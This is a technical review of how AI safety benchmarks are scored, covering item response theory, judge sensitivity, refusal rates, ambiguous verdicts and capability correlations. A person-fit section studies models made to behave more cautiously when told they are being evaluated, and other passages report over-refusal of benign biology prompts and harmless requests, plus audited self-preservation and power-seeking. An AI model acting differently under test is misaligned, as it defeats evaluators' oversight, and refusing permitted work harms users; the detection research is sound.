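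This, though, compares two alternative ways of grouping the items. Most categories include both standard and contextual prompts, so the seven-category version drops that distinction but divides the items more finely by subject. Testing whether categories add information beyond prompt types would require a version with both, which Stewart and colleagues did not fit.

The test is also easy for categories to pass, because the hidden answers came from models whose other answers were used in the fit. The result is good evidence that some groups of items have distinct patterns, but not that a category score would help to predict the behaviour of a new model. The 81 models are also not independent, since 32 come from OpenAI or Anthropic and some are the same model under different settings, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. The estimates for single items are unreliable too,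 because there are nearly five times as many items as models.

The fitting procedure probably failed to find a good solution for the standard two-parameter version with one trait. That version had a log-loss of 0.470, much worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version in which all items share one slope. Because it is more flexible, it should fit the training answers at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply a log-loss on those answers of about 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the simpler version. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the table uses the best one-trait version, which adds a minimum chance of a pass to each item. With equal slopes throughout, three traits still have a lower log-loss than one (0.263 compared with 0.330).

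### Why copyright stands apart

Without the copyright items, a second trait lowers the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The improvement appeared in all five splits, so standard and contextual prompts probably differ somewhat. But the gain spread over all 398 items is 0.011, about a sixth of the 0.064 gained by separating prompt types on the full benchmark. Even 0.011 may be an overestimate, because the one-trait model in this comparison was the two-parameter version, which had done very badly on the full data. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the seven-category analysis without copyright, so we don't know how much the other six categories would add to a single score for the remaining items.

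They attribute the copyright result to memorisation, which would make the score depend on what a model remembers from its training as well as on what it refuses.

Their correlations also allow a rough check against Haberman's criterion. If the traits behave like true pass rates with equal spread, the overall score explains about half of the variance in copyright pass rates, but more than 80% for standard and contextual prompts. The reliability of a score based on 100 copyright items should easily exceed one half, so copyright is worth reporting separately. The case for separating the other two prompt types is much less clear.

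The judge could be another reason copyright looks different. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote twelve differently worded sets of judge instructions with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each set to judge six models' responses to HarmBench. The share of copyright responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it alone could move the overall rate by 9.9 points, compared with at most 2.7 for the other six categories together.

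The wording matters more because it affected some models more than others. DeepSeek V3's overall rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Zhang suggests that copyright responses are often ambiguous, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. The copyright trait in HELM may therefore partly reflect how often models give borderline responses, as well as how much they memorised. Running HarmBench's original text-matching program on HELM's stored copyright responses would be a good test of the memorisation explanation.

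In Zhang's results, the harassment category could not add information because the judge found none of the six models' responses to its 25 requests harmful, whatever the wording.

### Differential item functioning

Stewart and colleagues' second test compares models from different developers. If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item. Psychometricians use the term "differential item functioning" for cases where two groups at the same level pass an item at different rates. It does not arise just because one developer's models are safer overall, since the test compares only models at a similar level.

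The comparison covered 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, sorted into three bands by their estimated trait. For each item, Stewart and colleagues combined the bands into a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio,

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

where $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the numbers of OpenAI models in band $s$ that pass and fail the item, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are the same numbers for Anthropic, and $N_s$ is the total in the band. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 6 of 8 OpenAI models in a band pass an item and 1 of 4 Anthropic models does, the ratio for that band is $(6 \times 3)/(2 \times 1)$, or 9.

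Thirteen of the 398 items crossed a strict threshold, set so that if developers did not differ, there would be only a 5% chance of even one item crossing it. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched the models on a separate trait for each prompt type, only one item crossed it. When they matched on a separate trait for each of the seven categories, two items did, both in cybercrime.

For example, suppose an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both pass 80% of HarmBench, but one fails mostly copyright items and the other mostly contextual ones. They will differ on many individual copyright items even though their overall scores match. Most of those differences disappear if we instead compare each model with others that have similar copyright scores. The drop from 13 to 1 therefore suggests that developers differ mainly on whole groups of items, which is a good reason to report scores for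 those groups.

The test does not show that the developers' models behave alike. If Anthropic had trained its models especially hard on copyright requests, the effect would be part of the copyright trait used for matching, and the test would miss it, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. Smaller differences on single items also remain. Under a looser threshold, the number of items showing a difference fell from 94 to 50 of 398 when they matched on three traits instead of one, but only about 20 would be expected by chance.

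Some of these flags may be false alarms. The thresholds come from simulations that treat models as independent, but models from one developer tend to fail the same items. GPT-4o is also one of HELM's two judges as well as one of the 21 OpenAI models, so it may respond differently to the two developers' styles. But differential functioning is common elsewhere. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared other languages with English and found it in 48% of the items in a set of maths problems and 32% of those in a general knowledge test. The nearest figure for HarmBench is the 94 items (24%) flagged at the looser threshold, although the methods differ.

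(Open and closed models showed no differential functioning by the strict threshold, even though closed models passed 78% of HarmBench and open ones only 51%.)

### Category profiles on other benchmarks

Large gaps between categories are common. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% across ten domains, yet none of the six best models gave mostly safe responses on privacy and impersonation. That is a useful warning, but a category that is hard for every model can still be redundant with the overall score. *HarmProfile* (2026), which uses 15 categories, makes the stronger claim that risks concentrate in different categories for different models.

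*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found such differences in biology. It contains 47 protein-design tasks in eight subdomains, with three versions of each task. The benign version concerns a harmless human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Each of 19 models received all 141 prompts five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

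According to Weidener and colleagues, a model's overall refusal rate poorly predicts its rate in any specific subdomain. They don't report a correlation, but some of the differences are large. GPT-5.5 refused 66% of all prompts but 97% of those about bioinformatics scripting (writing code to analyse biological data). Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about 75% of all prompts but only 47% to 48% of the scripting ones. Even if only the 15 scripting prompts are counted as independent observations, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on them is about 3.6 standard errors higher than each Claude model's.

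However, the claim is probably too strong as a statement about all 19 models. Eleven of them refused fewer than 10% of prompts overall and very few in any subdomain. Kimi K2.6, at 94.6% overall, must have refused most prompts in almost every subdomain. Across the whole group, overall and subdomain refusal rates would likely be highly correlated. The overall rate is a poor guide mainly for the seven models that refused between 46% and 95% of prompts, and researchers most need to know which tasks will fail with those models. Anthropic's four models together refused 44% of the benign prompts, but the rate was 10% for predicting protein structures and 84% for designing enzymes.

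Dividing the prompts by risk changes how the models compare even more than dividing them by subject does. Weidener and colleagues subtract each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts. The result, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate but a $J$ of only 0.04. Grok 4.20 has the seventh-highest overall refusal rate and the highest $J$, at 0.79. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose from 75% to 91% while $J$ fell from 0.67 to 0.23. $J$ fell because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and nearly all of the new refusals were on benign ones.

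But $J$ depends on which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts still describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't clearly right. Weidener and colleagues also tested 15 openly harmful prompts. If these replace the dual-use prompts in the calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's $J$ rises from 0.13 to 0.92 and GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06.

Subdomain scores may also reflect filters outside the model. Weidener and colleagues' judges attributed 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals to safety policy, which suggests that most of them came from a few standard templates, possibly produced by such a filter. If so, Anthropic could change its subdomain scores by adjusting the filter without changing the model.

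### When the difference comes from the judge

Judges can agree fairly well on the overall rate of harm while disagreeing about where it lies. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on. Three safety classifiers then judged every response. The table gives the percentage that each classifier marked as unsafe, for five of the 20 categories and overall:

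| Category | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All 20 categories | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

ShieldGemma's near-zero rate for fraud is probably due to its policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Fraud fits poorly under any of these. Across all 20 categories, ShieldGemma's rates have a correlation of only 0.16 with LlamaGuard's and 0.35 with WildGuard's, compared with 0.53 between LlamaGuard's and WildGuard's. A developer looking for its models' weakest category would therefore get a different answer from each judge. Overall comparisons are more robust, since Indira Saravanan and Fraser found broadly the same trends with all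 three.

Comparisons between models are least reliable when the judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varied with both the harm category and the tested model. On responses to direct requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a Gemma model.

Judges also apply different standards of safety, especially on topics without obvious violence. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge GPT-4o mini's responses to two groups of prompts. One group asked for advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance, and the other concerned violence, self-harm and crime. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not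 give such advice at all. The same responses could therefore earn a very good or a very bad category score, depending on the judge.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that judges were less consistent about advice than about violence when they saw the same response in six languages. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance. For Gemma 3 27B, alpha was 0.29 on the safety of advice and 0.75 on violence, even though its verdicts matched in 99% of comparisons on advice and 95% on violence. Gemma gave nearly all of the advice the same verdict, so most of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The low alpha is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, but verdicts this uniform can hardly distinguish one advice response from another.

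Evaluators can check for this problem by estimating category differences for each judge on its own. For HarmBench, they could fit the seven category traits separately to GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1 405B's scores, then see whether the same models stand out in the same categories. Stewart and colleagues combined the two judges into one strict pass mark, so their analysis can't separate the judges' biases from the models' behaviour. A difference that appears with only one judge probably comes from that judge, but one that appears with both could still reflect a shared bias.

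## Do graded scores and patterns of answers add to a pass rate?

A pass rate is based only on whether the judge passed each response. A judge can also grade how severe or specific a response is, estimate whether it would help a wrongdoer, or mark it as ambiguous. Without any new grading, evaluators can also look at which prompts a model fails.

### Grading whether a response is useful

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, count a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, addresses the request and would help someone carry it out. Under this definition, a response that promises a step-by-step guide but stops before giving any steps does not count as harmful.

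They tested nearly 20 judges and text metrics on about 270 harmful prompts. Each prompt came with four harmful responses and eight harmless ones: three safe, three off-topic, one that repeats the request and one that promises help but then stops. A judge earns half a point on a prompt if it scores all four harmful responses above all the safe ones. It earns another half if it also scores them above the off-topic and useless ones, or a quarter if they tie. A yes-or-no judge that detected unsafe content perfectly but ignored relevance and usefulness would get 0.75.

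The best language model judge also got 0.75, and HarmBench's own judge got 0.44. Language model judges were good at recognising refusals but overrated empty promises. GPT-4o gave these an average of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with instructions that told it to treat them as safe. With another set of instructions, which uses a five-point scale, responses that only repeated the request averaged 4.7, while harmful responses obtained with one jailbreak method averaged 4.0. A graded score can therefore be less accurate than a pass mark even though it makes finer distinctions.

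The highest score, 0.82, went to a simple program that counts how many of the words in a harmful reference response also appear in the tested response. That score may reflect this test more than judging in general, since an empty promise shares few words with a full set of instructions. To use the program, evaluators would also need a harmful reference response for every prompt.

Yang and colleagues rank judges, not models, so we don't know whether grading usefulness would change how models rank on safety. It would probably matter most for weak models, which often agree to a request and then produce nothing usable.

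### Ambiguous verdicts

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Their judges scored harmful responses 0, ambiguous ones 0.5 and safe ones 1. On HarmBench, a response was ambiguous if the model neither did what the prompt asked nor clearly refused. An average of 55% of responses scored 0.5 on HarmBench, compared with 35% on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories taken from regulations and company policies.

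When so many verdicts are ambiguous, the average depends heavily on what 0.5 is taken to mean. Two of the models have the same average on AIR-Bench:

| | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Average | Rank if ambiguous counts as safe | Rank if ambiguous counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 14% | 64% | 22% | 0.54 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42% | 8% | 50% | 0.54 | 14 | 4 (tied) |

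The ranks are calculated from the rounded rates that Shaik and colleagues publish. Across all 26 models, those rates give a rank correlation of only about 0.07 between the two ways of counting, even though both use the same responses and verdicts.

The ambiguity rate therefore adds a lot of information to the average for these models, but most of it is not about safety. GPT-2 Medium, which dates from 2019, often replies incoherently whatever the prompt. Shaik and colleagues trained classifiers on features of the prompts and responses, such as length and fluency, using 20 of the models. The classifiers predicted which responses from the other six were ambiguous with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on AIR-Bench and 0.83 on HarmBench, where guessing gives 0.50.

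Rankings were much steadier where ambiguous (0.5) verdicts were rare. Shaik and colleagues compared the best and worst ranks of 16 of the models under different treatments of these verdicts. On HarmBench, the gap averaged 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with Llama 3.1 405B. On SimpleSafetyTests, where GPT-4o called only 6% of responses ambiguous, the gap was about one place with either judge. Larger models also get far fewer ambiguous verdicts on AIR-Bench, so the problem mainly affects small models.

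Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average by the share of verdicts that are not ambiguous, but this can rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. On HarmBench, a small chat model called Danube2 gave harmful responses to 51% of prompts and had the worst average of all. The adjustment raises it 14 places to 12th, above GPT-2 Small, which gave harmful responses to 1%. Reporting the harmful, ambiguous and safe rates separately avoids this problem and requires two more numbers.

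### Tail measures

An average can also hide how harm is spread over prompts. The 10% attack success rate in the first section could come from every prompt succeeding a tenth of the time or from the same tenth of prompts succeeding every time. A tail measure describes the worst prompts. One example is the 90th percentile of harm probability, which only a tenth of prompts exceed.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) report such percentiles for methods meant to keep a model safe while a developer trains it on new data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 3.5 9B to sort news articles, with harmful examples making up half of the training data. They then gave it 700 harmful prompts, and a classifier estimated the probability that each response was harmful. The harmful rate is the share of responses with an estimated probability above 0.4.

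| Method | Harmful rate | 90th percentile of harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.622 | 0.938 |
| Booster | 0.622 | 0.845 |

For both methods, the standard deviation across three repeated training runs was below 0.01, much smaller than the difference in the tail. A developer choosing between the methods by harmful rate would see no difference.

Across methods, though, the tail measure and the rate give similar rankings. Their rank correlation is about 0.85 for the nine methods in this experiment, including training with no defence, and 0.97 for a smaller Qwen model trained to classify film reviews. Tail measures can also saturate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper percentiles were close to 1 whatever the method, so Entesari and Fazlyab reported the median instead.

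Caution is also needed because the classifier's probability measures its confidence that a response is harmful, not how much damage the response could do. A confident verdict on an insult can score higher than a hesitant one on a weapons recipe. A percentile also depends on few prompts. With 700 prompts, 70 lie above the 90th percentile, but a category of 25 prompts has only two or three there.

### Ten prompts can reproduce a ranking

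If the aim is only to rank models, most prompts are redundant. Adaptive testing exploits this by choosing each prompt according to the model's earlier results. It starts from an average estimate of the model's trait, gives the most informative prompt, updates the estimate and repeats. In item response theory, the information from prompt $j$ is

$$I_j(\eta) = \beta_j^2\, P_j(\eta)\,\big(1 - P_j(\eta)\big)$$

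where $\eta$ is the model's trait, $P_j$ is its chance of passing and $\beta_j$ is the prompt's slope. With a slope of 2, a prompt that the model has a 50% chance of passing gives 1 unit of information, and one that it has a 95% chance of passing gives only 0.19.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose factor analysis separated refusal from truthfulness, tested adaptive prompt selection on models they had left out when fitting the prompts' parameters. About ten adaptively chosen prompts produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. They also estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts did. But with 50 prompts, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

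Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, got a more extreme result on AIR-Bench. Six adaptive prompts ranked ten held-out models with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. Six prompts can't cover 314 risk categories, so most categories contribute little to the overall ranking. But on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, the adaptive method still had not reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

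Even with a correlation of 0.93, a model's rank would typically be off by about five places in a group of 45, roughly the number of models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out. That is accurate enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between the top three. A short test that reproduces the total score also does not reproduce the category scores. It would probably give Model A and Model B from the first section about the same score, and might never test Model B on a category 4 prompt.

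### Person-fit

The pattern of passes and failures contains information even when the total barely changes. Psychometricians use person-fit statistics to find exam candidates who may have cheated or answered carelessly. These statistics compare a candidate's answers with the answers item response theory predicts for someone of the same estimated ability. A candidate who fails many easy questions and passes many hard ones fits the prediction poorly, even with an ordinary total.

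Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this to models that behave more safely during a test than they normally would, a form of sandbagging. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 HarmBench prompts. Some instructions applied to every prompt, some only to the model's weakest harm category, and some only to prompts with a trigger phrase. They set the threshold for flagging a run so that 10% of 171 unaltered models would cross it.

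| When the model became more cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit | Shift in estimated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| On every prompt | 11 of 31 | 1.69 (median) |

Person-fit flagged at least 80% of the runs with selective changes under each of three wordings of the instructions. It was much worse at catching uniform caution, because a model that becomes more careful everywhere looks like an ordinary, safer model. The overall estimate was more useful for those runs, and comparing it with the same model's past estimate on a 40-prompt test flagged 84% of them. Using both methods caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

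This is one of the few cases where a sub-metric clearly improves the prediction of something outside the score, because the researchers knew which runs they had altered. However, the instructions were simple prompts, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might leave a less obvious pattern. The roughly 30 runs per row also reuse the same models with different wordings, so the detection rates are less certain than they would be with that many independent runs.

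As with any test for a rare flaw, most flags could be false alarms. If 2 models in 100 were altered, about 10 of the 12 flagged models would be unaltered. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how dangerous the hidden behaviour is.

Person-fit analysis is also harder with a ten-prompt test. Detection still worked when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cut the test to 100 prompts, but an adaptive test of ten would leave very few answers to examine. Such a test would tend to use prompts that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail, so neither result would be surprising.

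Individual answers can also distinguish models with matching scores. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had scores too close for a 40-prompt test to separate on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in each of these pairs still got different verdicts on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts. Some of these differences are noise. Repeating TruthfulQA on the same model changed a median of 25% of verdicts, which would account for about 200 of the 1,052.

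### Can item-based estimates separate the safest models?

When most models pass nearly every prompt, their pass rates are hard to compare. Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory, which estimates an underlying trait for each model from its pattern of answers, can help. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of their 77 models passed more than 95% of 1,000 prompts, but the estimated traits of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart on this scale.

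Much of this separation comes from a change of scale. Pass rates of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 failures and 1 failure, a difference of about 6.5 standard errors, so the raw counts already separate these models. Converting the rates to log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8 units without item response theory. The conversion also exaggerates small differences near the ceiling. Models with one and three failures are 1.1 units apart in log-odds, but their failure counts differ by only about one standard error.

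The five units are not five standard deviations of real models either. If traits had the assumed average of 0 and standard deviation of 1, about 12% of models would be above 1.19, but at least 87% are. The assumption also pulls extreme estimates towards zero. If the prompts' slopes are around 1, a model with a trait of 6.06 should fail about six more prompts than it did. A weaker assumption would push the top models further apart, so the size of the gap depends partly on which assumption the analyst chose.

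Item response theory can add information by giving more weight to failures on prompts with steep slopes, so two models with five failures each could get different estimates. But the estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with the pass rates on every benchmark. Most of the models on AnthropicRedTeam have pass rates above 95%, so their order can't change much.

The weights are also hard to estimate when nearly every model passes. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 prompts with the steepest slopes in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their slope on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme slopes raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues use priors too, but report no standard errors for the top models.

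The separation between the models at the extremes is therefore real, but pass rates already show it, and the finer ranking of models that are close together is unproven. A split-half test would help settle whether that ranking is reliable. Evaluators could randomly split the prompts in half, estimate the traits of the 67 models from each half, and check whether the two sets of estimates agree better than the two sets of pass rates.

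### Correlated traits in behavioural audits

Automated behavioural audits score each model on many traits instead of giving a single pass rate. These scores overlap a good deal. Gautam and colleagues found that Petri's 38 dimensions fell into a few clusters.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54, and 95% of the correlations were positive. One component explained 60% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only that one. The study reports an internal consistency of 0.978, but this figure is high partly because there are so many behaviours. Even if the average correlation were 0.10, the internal consistency of 37 behaviours would be 0.80.

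We can use these numbers to estimate roughly when a single behaviour is worth reporting. If the overall component explains 60% of the variance in a typical behaviour's observed score, it explains $0.60/R_s$ of the variance in the true score, where $R_s$ is the behaviour's reliability. Haberman's criterion then requires $R_s > 0.60/R_s$, or a reliability above about 0.78. The study used 877 scenarios, only about 24 per behaviour, so many behaviours may be less reliable than that.

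Self-preservation was the clearest exception to the general pattern. Its lowest correlation with another behaviour was −0.26, so an overall alignment score could hide a model's self-preservation. But with 24 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.60 to 0.16, which includes zero even without adjusting for its being the lowest of 666 correlations.

A few factors also explain most of the variation in agents' working habits. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found two factors that explained 78% of the variance in what agents do and four that explained 71% of the variance in how they write. The smallest writing factor, a tendency to use words such as "always" and "never", was the least stable when the researchers held out some of the tasks.

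Correlations across released models may simply reflect how much care each developer took. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) instead compared versions of the same model in which researchers had brought out particular traits. It covered three models and 19 traits. In each model, narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy belonged mainly to one factor, with average loadings (correlations with the factor) of 0.73 to 0.86.

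Even loadings this high leave much of the variance unexplained. Power-seeking loads at 0.81 and sycophancy at 0.73, so if they share only this factor, their correlation is about 0.59. A sycophancy score would then explain about 35% of the variance in power-seeking, which makes it a poor substitute for testing power-seeking directly.

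## Do safety scores say more than a trivial baseline or a capability score?

Some AI models score worse on a safety test than a program that always gives the same answer. Other safety scores mostly reflect a model's general capability, which knowledge and reasoning tests already measure. If an aggregate score has either problem, a sub-metric can improve on it and still give readers very little information.

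### Always answering "unsafe"

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He et al., 2024) tests whether language models can recognise danger in records of what AI agents have done. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent also turns off the security cameras. Each model labels the 569 records safe or unsafe. Human annotators judged 52.7% of them unsafe.

Yuan and colleagues rank models by F1, which combines two rates. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of unsafe records that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

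$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading the record. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply $p$, the share of records that are unsafe, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For R-Judge this is 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* tested 21 models on the benchmark's current version, which has 571 records and the same share of unsafe ones. Five models did worse than the program, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.57.

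Yuan and colleagues had compared their 11 models with random guessing, which is easier to beat than always answering "unsafe". A program that answers "unsafe" with probability $q$ has a recall of $q$ and a precision of $p$, the share of cases that are unsafe, so its F1 is $2pq/(p+q)$. This is 0.513 for a coin flip and rises steadily as $q$ approaches 1. Lipton, Elkan and Narayanaswamy (2014) proved more generally, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, that a classifier with no information about the cases gets its best expected F1 by calling all of them positive. Four of the 11 models beat the coin flip, but only GPT-4o, at 0.745, beat always answering "unsafe".

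The constant answer scores differently on other measures. In the table below, specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels safe, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded published rates.

| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
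| Always "safe" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have almost the same F1, but Llama labelled nearly every record unsafe, while o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records and missed close to half of the unsafe ones. F1 doesn't show this difference because its formula leaves out records correctly labelled safe. Recall and specificity, reported separately, do distinguish the two models, so here they add information beyond F1.

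Balanced accuracy gives 0.5 to any program that ignores the records, no matter how often it answers "safe". It is Youden's $J$, the measure from RefusalBench, on a different scale. Specificity alone is as easy to game as F1, since a program that always answers "safe" gets perfect specificity.

The constant answer's F1 also depends on how common unsafe records are. It would be 0.18 if they made up 10% of the benchmark and 0.95 if they made up 90%. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. The constant answer is still not a useful monitor, because it flags every record and so doesn't reduce the number that people have to check.

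### Refusing everything

A program that refuses everything would pass every item in HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam. It would do worse on the other two benchmarks in HELM's five-benchmark average, passing only the 200 unsafe prompts among XSTest's 450 and failing BBQ, which requires choosing an answer. If each response were scored only as a pass or a fail, the program would average $(1+1+1+0.44+0)/5$, or 0.69. The six leading models in HELM's October 2025 results all averaged at least 0.8.

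A program that always picks "not answerable" would get all of BBQ's ambiguous questions right, because their passages don't settle who did what. It would fail the questions where the passage does contain the answer, which is a good reason to report the two kinds separately.

An agent can look perfectly safe by doing nothing. AgentHarm measures what share of each harmful task's grading criteria the agent meets. *Safety, or Just Capability?* uses 1 minus that share as the safety score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B (0.89) and Claude 3 Haiku (0.81) scored highest of the 18 models. Llama is one of the weakest models in the group on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

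Neither inability nor over-refusal seems to explain the AgentHarm ranking as a whole, though. In the published scores, AgentHarm safety has a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with GPQA. Its correlation with over-refusal is −0.01 across 17 models, after adjusting for capability. The second figure is weak evidence because only Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini refused more than 15% of the harmless prompts, so there was little over-refusal to correlate with safety.

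### Safetywashing

A capability score is a tougher baseline than a constant answer because it differs between models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely safety benchmarks follow capability scores. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, which is easy to do, even by accident, if a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model.

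They first built a capability composite from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They standardised each benchmark's scores across 26 chat models and put them in a matrix $B$, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The first principal component, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, is the direction along which the models differ most, and model $i$'s capability score is its position along that direction:

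$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This capability score captured 71% of the variance in the 12 capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Rank correlation with capability |
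|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
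| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. They tentatively distinguished tests of moral knowledge, on which more capable models did better, from tests of how models tend to behave, on which they did no better or did worse. They warned that researchers can't rely on such distinctions without measuring the correlation.

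Ren and colleagues' threshold addresses misleading claims rather than redundancy. They do not consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise a WMDP score by making a model more capable. But WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.88, so capability predicts 77% of the variance in WMDP ranks, more than for ETHICS. A reader who already has the capability score learns little from WMDP about how ordinary models rank. WMDP becomes informative when a developer has deliberately removed dangerous knowledge from a model, since that model's WMDP score should then differ from what its capability predicts.

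One of their examples shows how a finer measure can escape the problem. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Let $c$ be a model's confidence in an answer and $a_c$ the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. The score then splits into two parts:

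$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

A model that is always 70% confident and is right 70% of the time has zero calibration error and a Brier score of 0.21. A model that is always 95% confident and is right 90% of the time is slightly overconfident, yet it has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0925, because it is right more often. Across language models answering MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Brier score was almost entirely a measure of accuracy, with which it correlated at 0.955. The square root of the score's calibration component correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

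### What a correlation with capability leaves open

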